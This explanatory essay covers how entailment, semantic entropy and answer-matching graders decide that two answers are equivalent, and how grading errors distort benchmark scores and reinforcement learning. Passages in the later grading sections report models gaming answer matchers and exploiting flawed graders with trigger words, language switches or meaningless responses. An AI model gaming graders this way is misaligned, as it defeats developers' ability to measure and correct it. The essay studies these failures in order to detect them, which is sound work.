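Taken literally, the definition gives wrong answers in mathematics. "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes" can't be false, so each is true whenever the other is, and the definition would count them as meaning the same. Trained classifiers mostly avoid this problem because they learn from people's judgments about what a reader can infer from a sentence.

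### Negation, detail, hedges and names

| Question | Answer A | Answer B | A entails B? | B entails A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the log file there? | It is there | It is not there | No, contradicts it | No, contradicts it |
| How did the tests go? | They passed | They did not fail | Yes | No |
| When did the service launch? | 1 October 1998 | 1998 | Yes | No |
| What is the capital of France? | It's Paris | I think it's Paris | No | No |
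| Who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*? | Mark Twain | Samuel Clemens | Only with outside knowledge | Only with outside knowledge |

Adding "not" to a sentence changes one word but reverses the claim. Checking for entailment detects the reversal, but measuring word overlap does not. "The tests passed" and "the tests did not fail" are harder to separate. Tests that never ran did not fail, so an overseer who treats the two answers as the same could overlook a skipped test suite.

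When one sentence adds detail to another, the more detailed sentence entails the less detailed one, but not the reverse. In the reverse direction, a classifier should return "neutral", meaning neither entailment nor contradiction. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) cites earlier work in which people agreed much less about neutral pairs than about entailment or contradiction pairs, so human labels are least reliable for neutral pairs.

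The launch date example comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, in which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave the full date and others only the year. Their program put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer as a likely fabrication. Attaching the question to the answers did not help, because "when" does not specify how precise the answer should be.

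Someone marking a quiz would treat "It's Paris" and "I think it's Paris" as the same answer, even though the hedge changes what the sentence is literally about. The first is a claim about France and the second is a claim about the speaker, so either could be true without the other.

Two names for one person entail each other only for a reader who knows they refer to the same person. Even then, whether they are interchangeable depends on the question. "Samuel Clemens" is a correct answer to "What was Mark Twain's real name?", but "Mark Twain" is not. Shortened names can also mislead. "Einstein" is a correct answer to who wrote *Mozart: His Character, His Work*, but "Albert Einstein" is wrong, because the author was the musicologist Alfred Einstein.

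### Semantic entropy

Researchers use these groups to detect answers that a model has probably made up. If repeated answers to a question differ in meaning, the model is probably guessing. Farquhar and colleagues call an answer a confabulation if it is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

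Semantic entropy measures this variation. A program samples several answers, groups them by meaning and calculates

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

where *p*(*c*) is the probability of meaning *c*. Kuhn and colleagues estimate it by adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a simpler version that uses each group's share of the samples. It performed about as well and works with models that don't reveal their probabilities.

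Suppose a model answers the question about France's capital ten times, saying "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" three times and "Rome" twice. The table uses the simpler version and gives entropy in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Grouping | Group sizes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| By exact text | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 |
| By meaning | 8, 2 | 0.50 |
| By meaning, with one "It's Paris" wrongly split off | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
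| By meaning, with one "Rome" wrongly merged into "Paris" | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| Everything merged | 10 | 0 |

Comparing text makes the model look about twice as uncertain as it is. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) explains that splitting paraphrases makes a model look too uncertain, while merging different meanings makes it look too confident. If a team reviews every question with an entropy above 0.4, one misplaced "Rome" is enough for this question to go unreviewed. With a cut-off of 0.6, one misplaced "It's Paris" would trigger an unnecessary review.

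In practice, one wrong verdict could distort the entropy more than this. Most matchers treat identical strings identically, so a matcher that wrongly separates "It's Paris" from "Paris" would do so for all three copies and raise the entropy to 1.03. One that wrongly matches "Rome" with "Paris" would lower it to zero.

### How well it detects errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic word problems. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

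Longer texts are harder to compare because two paragraphs may agree on some points and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. They had a model write questions that each claim would answer, then sampled new answers and measured their entropy. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

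Small samples make semantic entropy too low on average, because they miss rare meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared estimates from ten samples with estimates from a hundred. They corrected the shortfall with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If *n* samples contain *k* meanings, and *f* of those meanings appear only once, the basic estimate of the total number of meanings is

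$$\frac{kn}{n-f}$$

The full correction reduced the mean squared error on biomedical questions from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83, depending on the model.

However, the correction can magnify a false split. When the ten answers are grouped correctly, no meaning appears only once, and the basic formula gives two meanings. If one "It's Paris" is wrongly counted as a separate meaning, the formula gives 3 × 10 / 9, or about 3.3, because it treats a meaning that appears only once as evidence that the sample missed others.

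A larger problem is that a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time, which gives an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not address such errors. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested the entropy method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions that models often repeat with confidence, and found an AUROC of only 0.58.

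Results with a newer model were weaker still. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on seven datasets, and standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62. Across the study, all the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of wrongly answered questions, depending on the dataset.

Repeated errors probably explain only part of that result. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings instead of by entailment. They also tested a score that used the same similarities without grouping the answers. With GPT-5.4, this score reached 0.75 on financial summaries and 0.77 on handwritten cheques, where the grouped version was no better than chance. So the samples differed in ways that helped predict errors, but the grouping hid those differences. For example, two cheque amounts that differ by one digit could easily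 have similar embeddings.

Entailment classifiers make a similar mistake with computer code. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), they put all the programs sampled for a prompt into one group on more than 80% of Python and SQL prompts, so semantic entropy was nearly useless for finding incorrect code. Grouping the programs by functional equivalence worked better with the same entropy formula, so what a program does when run is a more useful criterion for code than what its text appears to mean.

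### Accepting entailment in one direction

Some researchers use a looser rule, accepting two answers as equivalent if neither contradicts the other and at least one entails the other. Echarghaoui and colleagues use it to score solutions to puzzles, arguing that a partial match often leaves out only minor details. They cite Kuhn and colleagues for the approach, who actually required entailment in both directions. Farquhar and colleagues used the looser rule for biographies because the classifier they chose for that task missed some entailments that larger models recognised.

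The looser rule is not transitive. Suppose the question is where a meeting took place. "Paris" and "Rome" each entail "a city in Europe", so under the rule each counts as the same answer as "a city in Europe", even though "Paris" and "Rome" contradict each other.

The groups can therefore depend on which answer comes first. Kuhn and colleagues use centre-based grouping, with the first answer in each group as its centre. Suppose ten samples contain five answers of "Paris", three of "a city in Europe" and two of "Rome". If each new answer joins the first group that matches, the looser rule gives these results:

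| First answer | Groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | "Paris" with "a city in Europe"; "Rome" | 0.50 |
| "A city in Europe" | All ten together | 0 |
| "Rome" | "Rome" with "a city in Europe"; "Paris" | 0.69 |

If the answers are ordered at random, these outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The same ten answers can suggest complete certainty or considerable doubt, depending on their order. The strict rule always produces three groups and an entropy of 1.03. This arguably overstates the disagreement, because "a city in Europe" is compatible with either city.

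Echarghaoui and colleagues avoid this problem because they compare each solution with one correct answer and never form groups. But their rule can accept solutions that are too vague, because a full explanation entails many vaguer ones. If the correct answer is that a man died because his parachute failed, "a man died" would also pass.

Other studies keep the name "semantic entropy" but replace entailment. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), for example, groups answers whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.75. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fabricated answers, still requires entailment in both directions. Scores from studies that use different grouping rules may not be comparable, even when the entropy formula is the same.

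### Ignoring expressions of confidence

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge whether answers were equivalent and told it to ignore expressions of confidence or uncertainty. Under their instructions, "Jupiter" and "I think it's Jupiter" are the same, but "Mars" and "Maybe Venus" are different. This works well for scoring correctness, because a hedge does not change which planet the model named.

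The same instruction would defeat a test of whether a model expresses uncertainty. Suppose a developer trains a model to say when it is unsure. Before training, it answers "Jupiter" ten times, and afterwards it answers "I think it's Jupiter, but I'm not certain" ten times. The judge would put all twenty answers in one group, and the developer would conclude that training had changed nothing. To detect the change, a team could record each answer's claim and expressed confidence separately, and compare the answers on each.

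Xia and colleagues used the judge's groups to test methods that estimate how confident a model is. One of their measures, stability, is higher when a method gives equivalent answers the same confidence score. A method that sensibly gave "I think it's Jupiter" less confidence than "Jupiter" would therefore score lower on stability. The effect on their results was probably small, because their prompts asked for short answers without explanation, which leaves little room for hedges.

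Semantic entropy similarly misses expressed doubt when hedges are ignored. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) describes it as grouping "It's Paris" with "Paris, I think". Under that convention, ten hesitant answers of "Paris" have an entropy of zero, just like ten confident ones. Ten refusals of "unknown" would also have an entropy of zero, since they all mean the same thing. In their biography test, Farquhar and colleagues therefore set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

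### Accuracy and the order of comparison

Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 samples from each of two question sets to check their classifier. It was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and about 95% on questions about a passage of text. When they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, which makes a model's output more random, accuracy fell to 61% on 100 labelled cases. Many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words, and it is unclear when two such answers mean the same thing.

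An accuracy of 92.7% is less reassuring when a program makes several comparisons. If ten answers all mean the same thing, comparing the first with each of the others takes nine comparisons. If the errors are independent, all nine would be right only about half the time. The real figure is probably higher, because many short answers are exact repeats.

A small entailment classifier is sometimes a better choice than a language-model judge. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers, where its verdicts agreed well with people's, and a small classifier for short answers about biographies, where the classifier detected errors better. A team therefore needs to test its matcher on the kind of answers it will compare.

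Even under the strict rule, classifier errors make the groups depend on the order in which sentences are compared. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the relation behind these groups as symmetric and transitive, and mutual entailment is both. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier does not strictly fit this description, because it sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. They noticed no problem in practice because most pairs were clear-cut.

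Comparing new answers with a single member of each group is still common. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) does this with the same type of classifier that Kuhn and colleagues used. In some experiments, it shortens each pair of answers to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in total, so the classifier can't distinguish long answers that differ only in the removed text.

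*HEDGE* (2025), a method for questions about images, avoids dependence on order by comparing every pair of answers and chaining the matches. Ten answers make 45 pairs, each checked in both directions. A filter for contradictions prevents some of the false merges that chaining can cause.

For short factual answers, comparing meaning may not work better than comparing text. *Anchor and Check* (2026) tested several methods that look for errors by checking whether answers agree. On two sets of trivia and search questions, it replaced text matching, which ignored trivial formatting differences, with a small entailment classifier. Every method's AUROC fell by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points. The result applies to one small classifier, but it suggests that mistakes in judging meaning can outweigh the benefit of recognising paraphrases when most answers are a few words long.

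## When two answers count as the same in grading

Two sentences mean the same when each entails the other, but a grader usually needs only the answer to entail the reference answer. It should accept "Labrador" when the reference answer is "dog", because every Labrador is a dog, but reject "dog" when the reference answer is "Labrador", because "dog" leaves out the breed. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) told language models to apply this rule when comparing free-text answers with reference answers, a method they call answer matching. An answer could add information but had to include everything in the reference answer.

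Passing any answer that covers everything in the reference answer works only if the extra detail is true. Suppose a question asks what animal is in a photo, the photo shows a poodle and the reference answer is "dog". "Labrador" passes because a Labrador is a dog, but it is wrong. Chandak and colleagues told their grading models to compare the two answers and not to judge correctness, so catching such a mistake was not part of the models' task.

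Programs that compare mathematical expressions can be asymmetric too. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a widely used open-source grader, accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference answer is 1 < x < 2. By default it rejects 1 < x < 2 when the reference answer is the interval, even though both describe the same numbers. This default stops a model that is asked to solve an inequality from getting the mark by copying the inequality from the question.

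One-directional matching is not an equivalence relation. This isn't a problem when a grader compares each answer with one fixed reference, but the grader's verdicts can't be used to count how many different answers a model gave, because "Labrador" and "poodle" both match "dog" without matching each other.

### From a long response to a verdict

A response to a mathematics problem may run to thousands of words. A rule-based grader extracts the final answer, normalises it by putting it into a standard form, and compares it with the reference answer. A language-model grader can read the whole response and do all of this at once. Each approach has characteristic mistakes:

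| Step | Reference answer | Model's answer | Possible wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 5 | "he has 5 cars", with the 5 in a box | Rejected, because the program looks only for "Final answer is" |
| Normalisation | 10 cm | 10 m | Accepted, because the program drops units |
| Symbolic comparison | The solutions 1 and 2, stored as a set | (2, 1) | Rejected, because the program reads an ordered pair or an invalid interval |
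| Language-model grading | Canberra | Canberra or Sydney | Accepted, because the answer covers the reference answer |

Extraction can be too loose as well as too strict. A program that accepts the right number anywhere in a response will give credit even when the response goes on to give a different final answer. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, ran two existing mathematics graders on the same 100 responses. The strict grader, which required a clearly marked final answer, accepted none of the 60 wrong responses, while the more permissive one accepted ten. The strict grader could parse only 76 of the responses, compared with 90 for the other. Neither rejected any of the 40 right answers, so strictness caused no wrong rejections in this test, though it probably would with more varied formats.

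Normalisation removes differences that someone has decided do not matter. Math-Verify can reduce "10 cm" to 10, which helps if the reference answer has no unit. But dropping units from both answers would make "10 cm" match "10 m" and still leave "3 hours" different from "180 minutes". A grader that handles units properly has to convert them, and sometimes needs the question to determine which unit is required.

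Symbolic comparison uses computer algebra. One common method subtracts one expression from the other, simplifies the result and checks whether it is zero. This method matches √8 with 2√2, which a character comparison would not. But it also treats (x − 1)² and x² − 2x + 1 as the same, so a model asked to factorise x² − 2x + 1 could repeat the expression unchanged and get full marks.

Brackets are ambiguous because "(1, 2)" can mean a point, a pair of solutions or all the numbers between 1 and 2. Order matters for a point but not for a pair of solutions. The question usually makes the meaning clear, but a program that compares only the two answers has to pick a meaning without that context.

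Language models can use the question to resolve such ambiguities, but the instructions they are given can introduce other errors. Chandak and colleagues told their grading models to accept numerical answers within 1% of the reference answer. That tolerance is sensible for a measured voltage, but for a date it would allow 1990 when the reference answer is 1998, since the two numbers differ by only 0.4%.

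### How far the grader can move a score

In February 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, regraded the mathematics answers of all 3,751 models submitted to its public leaderboard. The test had 1,324 difficult problems, and the old grader looked for each answer in a set sentence. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the old grader marked correct answers wrong because they were in a box, or because it could not read intervals, matrices or percentages. It also treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different.

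Regrading with Math-Verify credited models with an average of 61 more correct answers, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. The gains were very uneven. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, largely because these models usually put answers in boxes. Some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking, but the top four stayed the same. The examples clearly show that the old grader made mistakes, but the regrading included no human check of the new verdicts, so it does not establish how many errors remain.

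Whether a grader should reject a right answer in the wrong format depends on what the test is meant to measure. Hugging Face notes that rejecting it is a problem if the aim is to measure mathematical ability. Someone testing whether a model follows instructions might want it rejected.

A case from May 2026 separates errors in extraction from errors in comparison. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) began with two graders that differed by about 20 points on the same responses from Qwen3 models. There were 500 problems with eight responses to each. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but the models had learned in training to put final answers in a box. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent, before and after training that taught it to write shorter responses:

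| Grader | 8B, before | 8B, after | 14B, before | 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads "Answer:" lines, compares text | 18.55 | 84.97 | 35.05 | 84.17 |
| Also reads boxes, compares text | 78.15 | 85.70 | 71.73 | 84.55 |
| Math-Verify, compares symbolically | 96.35 | 93.00 | 94.53 | 91.00 |

For the smaller model before training, reading boxed answers added 59.6 points to the score, and symbolic comparison added another 18.2. The 14B model led by 16.5 points under the first grader, but the 8B model led under the other two.

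The apparent effect of training also depended on the grader. Training raised the 8B model's score by 66 points under the first grader and lowered it by about 3 under Math-Verify. Much of the 66-point gain came from the model's simpler formatting. After training, the models more often gave only an "Answer:" line, which Math-Verify could not always read. Extending Math-Verify to read those lines raised the trained models' scores by 3.2 and 5.5 points, but raised the scores from before training by at most 0.7. Under the extended version, training lowered the 8B model's score by less than a point and raised the 14B model's by at least one.

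*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured false rejections without human labels. A program rewrote reference answers in ways that could not change their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was an error. Over 307,420 verdicts, the acceptance rates of four common graders on the same rewritten answers ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two configurations of one library disagreed on almost half of these answers. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on formats it was supposed to handle.

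The worst grader may reject fewer than 46% of the right answers models actually write, because models may use the troublesome formats less often than the rewriting program did. The method also cannot measure how often a grader accepts wrong answers.

### How grading errors can reverse a ranking

Let *a* be a model's true accuracy, ρ⁻ the share of its right answers that the grader rejects, and ρ⁺ the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts. Its observed accuracy is then

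$$a(1-\rho^-)+(1-a)\rho^+$$

Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and another 70%. The grader accepts 2% of each model's wrong answers. It rejects 15% of the first model's right answers, because that model writes them in an unusual format, and 2% of the second's.

| | Better model | Worse model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Right answers accepted | 0.80 × 0.85 = 68.0% | 0.70 × 0.98 = 68.6% |
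| Wrong answers accepted | 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.4% | 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.6% |
| Observed accuracy | 68.4% | 69.2% |

The worse model scores higher, as it will whenever the grader rejects more than 14% of the better model's right answers. This could affect more than leaderboard rankings. If a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 70% on a test of dangerous knowledge, the better model would miss that threshold and not get them.

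If the grader's error rates are the same for both models, its errors cannot reverse their ranking unless it is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one. The formula can be rewritten as ρ⁺ + *Ja*, where *J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. When *J* is positive, the better model still scores higher, though the gap between the models shrinks. An evaluator who knows the error rates can recover the true accuracy by subtracting ρ⁺ from the observed score and dividing by *J*.

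To do this, someone has to check a sample of verdicts for each model separately. If people check 200 correct answers and find that the grader rejected 15% of them, the margin of error on that rate is about 5 percentage points. A sample of that size can reveal a difference as large as the one in the example, but it can't settle close comparisons.

Rule-based graders reject right answers from some models more often than from others. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such graders on 8,000 responses, two to each of 4,000 problems drawn equally from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled the responses as right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with people's on a sample. Almost every answer the graders accepted was right (precision was above 99%), but on average they accepted only 86% of the right answers (their recall). Recall tended to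 be lower for stronger models, which solved problems whose answers were harder to compare, so a rule-based grader may underrate the best models most.

Answers that are hard to compare make the differences between graders much larger. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested several on 750 responses to 250 such problems. They included a reward model, which gives each response a score for quality, and counted a response as accepted if its score reached a chosen threshold. Their published accuracy figures imply that about 51.5% of the responses were right. The last column applies the formula above to that figure:

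| Grader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules from the verl library | 10.1% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Math-Verify, used directly | 38.6% | 1.6% | 21% |
| Math-Verify, as set up in verl | 68.4% | 0.0% | 35% |
| Language model trained to grade | 49.5% | 6.3% | 29% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 70% |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 50% |

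The same responses could score anything from 5% to 70%, depending on how they are graded. The reward model with a threshold of 5 comes closest to the true figure, but it grades about a quarter of the responses incorrectly. Its score is close because it happens to accept about as many wrong answers as it rejects correct ones, and this balance would not hold for a model with a different true accuracy. Tao and colleagues attribute some of the missed answers in the second row to lists that the program did not recognise as sets.

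### Language models as graders

The case for language-model graders is strongest when they have a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues measured agreement between graders with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If two graders each mark 70% of answers right, they would agree 58% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, π is (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.76.

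On difficult mathematics problems, DeepSeek V3 scored 0.72 when it judged answers unaided and 0.98 when it had the reference answer. A much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached 0.97 with the reference answer, since it only had to recognise the solution rather than solve the problem. However, these scores measure agreement with a rule-based program, so accepting a right answer that the program had rejected would count as an error.

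For science and general-knowledge questions, two of the researchers graded the answers by hand. The best recent models agreed with them about as well as the two researchers agreed with each other. But the comparison covered only questions that both researchers considered specific enough to have a single answer. This excluded many questions, especially in law, psychology and history, where grading is probably harder.

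Answer matching is also a poor choice when many different answers are correct. If the task is to produce any network that contains a loop, comparing a model's network with one stored example could reject a correct answer. Checking directly for a loop is easier and more accurate.

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared graders on 3,989 university-level and competition questions in four sciences. Its human annotators treated "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same. They also marked a response wrong if it reached the right result but then stated a different final answer. When graders saw only the extracted answer and had to reply briefly, the best specialised model correctly graded 96.5% of chemistry answers and 89.1% of answers overall. Since the four subjects were about equal in size, its accuracy in mathematics must have been about 79%. General models accepted more right answers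 that were worded differently, but they also tended to accept more wrong ones.

Some grading mistakes depend on who or what wrote the answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) used three models to grade free-text answers from six chatbots to 150 news questions. The graders disagreed most on heavily paraphrased answers in Russian and French, and on answers from Claude and Gemini Flash that surrounded the main point with explanation. All three still ranked the chatbots in the same order. The gap they measured for each chatbot differed between graders by at most 4%, though that would be enough to reorder two chatbots with nearly equal scores.

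This does not show that a model favours its own answers, and Chandak and colleagues found no sign of that in the three grading models they compared. A preference for short answers, or for answers worded like the reference answer, could produce a similar bias. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that model graders relied more on words shared with the reference answer than medical experts did, and often missed contextual errors.

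A larger model is not always the more reliable grader. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), three models graded answers to questions about medical images and disagreed on 55 of them. GPT-5 alone rejected 27 of those answers, and a medical expert sided with the other two graders, both Qwen models, on 23 of the 27. The sample includes only disputed answers, so it is weak evidence of GPT-5's overall accuracy, but it suggests that GPT-5 was too strict.

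A model that knows how it will be graded might try to raise its score without knowing more about the subject. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) told two models to write longer answers, to be vague or offer several possibilities when unsure, or to give the right answer first and contradict it later. Four models, some of them the same as the models answering, then graded the results on more than 3,500 questions. Scores mostly fell. For example, one vague answer said that wavelengths were shorter "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number", where the ordinary answer gave the factor as one-ninth. A grader that requires an answer to cover the reference answer should reject the vague version.

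One exception was the smallest grader, Gemma-2-2B, which gave inflated scores on one set of questions and sometimes marked every answer right. Graders that could award partial credit were also easier to influence than those that had to choose between right and wrong. But the study counted any increase in partial credit as a success, so the two types of grader are hard to compare directly.

The result is reassuring about simple tactics fixed in advance, but it doesn't settle the important case of a model in training, which can try many variations and keep whatever works. The graders were also told to be strict, whereas the instructions Chandak and colleagues used explicitly allow additional answers.

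### What grading errors teach a model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several responses to a problem, and a grader gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The grader's mistakes therefore affect both the model's score and what it learns.

If errors are random, a right answer earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is *J*, the same quantity that shrinks the gap between two models' scores. With a perfect grader, *J* is 1. With ρ⁻ at 0.15 and ρ⁺ at 0.02, *J* is 0.83, so right answers still have a clear advantage, but the model learns more slowly. If *J* is zero, the rewards don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and if it is negative, they favour wrong answers.

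Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which lowered *J* to 0.2. The model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, and other experiments with limited training time ended with lower accuracy. Random errors can therefore harm training, and *J* alone does not predict by how much. In a coding experiment with *J* fixed at 0.3, training gave a worse result when most errors were false acceptances than when most were false rejections.

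Systematic errors are more dangerous because the model can learn to cause them. Suppose a model solves 30% of its problems. With the error rates above, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 0.27. If the grader always accepts responses with some irrelevant feature, those responses earn 1. Training then favours the feature over solving the problem. The feature might appear in only one response in a thousand at first, so a test of the grader before training could easily miss it.

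In controlled experiments cited by Gupta and Joshi, a model's accuracy ended at 0.6% when the grader wrongly rewarded any response containing a particular word, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader. When the error occurred only half the time, the model did not exploit it because the advantage was too small. A model also has to produce the rewarded feature occasionally before training can reinforce it, which may be why some weaker models fail to exploit a flawed grader.

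False rejections can teach the wrong behaviour too. In one experiment the grader rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. More often, systematic rejections teach a model to use whatever format the grader can parse. This may be harmless, but part of the improvement during training is then just better formatting.

In a more realistic setting, Huang and colleagues found that improving a grader's results on a fixed set of answers did not make it safer to train against. They trained a small language model to grade answers, which raised its recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73% on answers that rule-based grading had rejected. When they used this grader to train another model, rewards rose sharply after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's assessment of that model's answers declined. The model had learned to exploit the grader by writing meaningless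 responses that it accepted.

An increase in accuracy does not prove that a grader is sound. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains did not carry over to Llama models. Researchers disagree about why, and one possibility is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. The difference between model families also limits the wider evidence, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

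### Rules, models or both

Rules are the safest choice for grading short mathematical answers in predictable formats. They are fast and consistent, and they rarely accept a wrong answer. But they can also reject right answers. Huang and colleagues found that rules accepted fewer than 60% of the right answers to general science questions. Some rules also test only a rough substitute for correctness, which a model can learn to satisfy without answering correctly.

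Language models can handle paraphrases, unit conversions and alternative names that nobody wrote a rule for. This flexibility is often worth a few false acceptances in a one-off evaluation, but it is riskier in training. Huang and colleagues found that graders which write out their reasoning before deciding were easier to fool than xVerify, a family of specialised models that return a verdict directly. When they trained a model against an xVerify grader, the rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one experiment with one pair of models.

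A common hybrid applies rules first and sends only the rejected answers to a language model. Huang and colleagues used an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second grader, which raised average accuracy after training from 55.0% to 57.3% but made training take 25.7% longer. The gain on general science was 3.6 points.

This hybrid can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it reduces false negatives and may increase false positives. Suppose the rules reject 15% of right answers and accept no wrong ones. If the language model accepts half of those rejected right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, ρ⁻ falls to 7.5%, ρ⁺ rises to 5%, and *J* rises from 0.85 to 0.875. If it accepts 8% of the wrong answers instead, *J* falls to 0.845, which is worse than using the rules alone. Every rejected answer is also another opportunity to exploit the language model, and the grader that failed in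 Huang and colleagues' experiment was part of such a hybrid.

Tao and colleagues limit this risk by using a reward model only to rank responses within two groups, those the rules accepted and those they rejected. Scores stay within a narrow range around 1 for accepted responses and around 0 for rejected ones, so a rejected response can't outscore an accepted one. A right answer that the rules missed can still score higher than other rejected responses. On problems with hard-to-compare answers, a model trained this way scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for rules alone and 54.6 for the reward model alone.

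Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring any grader's two error rates on the model's own responses at the start and end of training. They also advise tracking a trusted second measure of correctness alongside the reward, because a gap between the two is often the first sign that the model is exploiting the grader.

Some tasks, such as essays, have no reference answer to match. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of having models score open-ended work against written criteria. Giving the model a single scoring guide worked best, ahead of methods that rewrote the guide or divided it into many smaller judgments. In several cases it matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost, though the human comparison was a small pilot. These scores measure only how good each answer is, so two essays with the same score may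 have nothing else in common.

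## When two reports describe the same bug

Once someone fixes a bug, the fix can serve as a reference answer, because two reports that it resolves probably described the same bug. Until then there is no reference answer, so whoever sorts the reports has to judge from how the program failed, where it failed, or a theory about the cause.

### Symptom, location, cause and fix

Two reports share a symptom if the program fails in the same way, for example by crashing with the same error. They share a location if it fails at the same place in the code. They share a root cause if one defect produced both failures, and a fix if one change to the code stops both.

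These criteria give different answers when a program can reach one bug by several routes. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a function called `format` that corrupts a piece of text. `format` passes the text to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, where the program crashes. Two other functions, `f` and `g`, call `format`, so a crash can start from either.

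For the opposite case, suppose a function called `read_header` copies a name and then a value into memory without checking the length of either. A long name crashes the program at line 40, and a long value crashes it at line 52.

| Criterion | One bug in `format`, reached from `f` and `g` | Two bugs in `read_header` |
|---|---|---|
| Same symptom | Counts one | Counts one |
| Same location | Counts one by crashing line, two by full chain of calls | Counts two by line, one by function |
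| Same root cause | Counts one | Counts two, or one if the cause is "nobody checks lengths" |
| Same fix | Counts one | Counts two if each copy gets its own check, one if a single check limits the whole header |

Counting bugs by their symptoms gives the right number for `format` partly by luck. Corrupted text could just as easily crash the program on one route and print nonsense on the other.

Whether two crashes count as having the same location depends on how much of their call stacks is compared. When a program crashes, its call stack lists the functions that were running, most recent first. A stack hash is a fingerprint of the top few entries. With three entries (`output`, `prepare`, `format`), the crashes from `f` and `g` match. With five, they differ, because one stack contains `f` and the other contains `g`. With only two, they would also match a crash from any other buggy function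 that passes corrupted text to `prepare`. Three is the right number for this program, but another program might need a different one.

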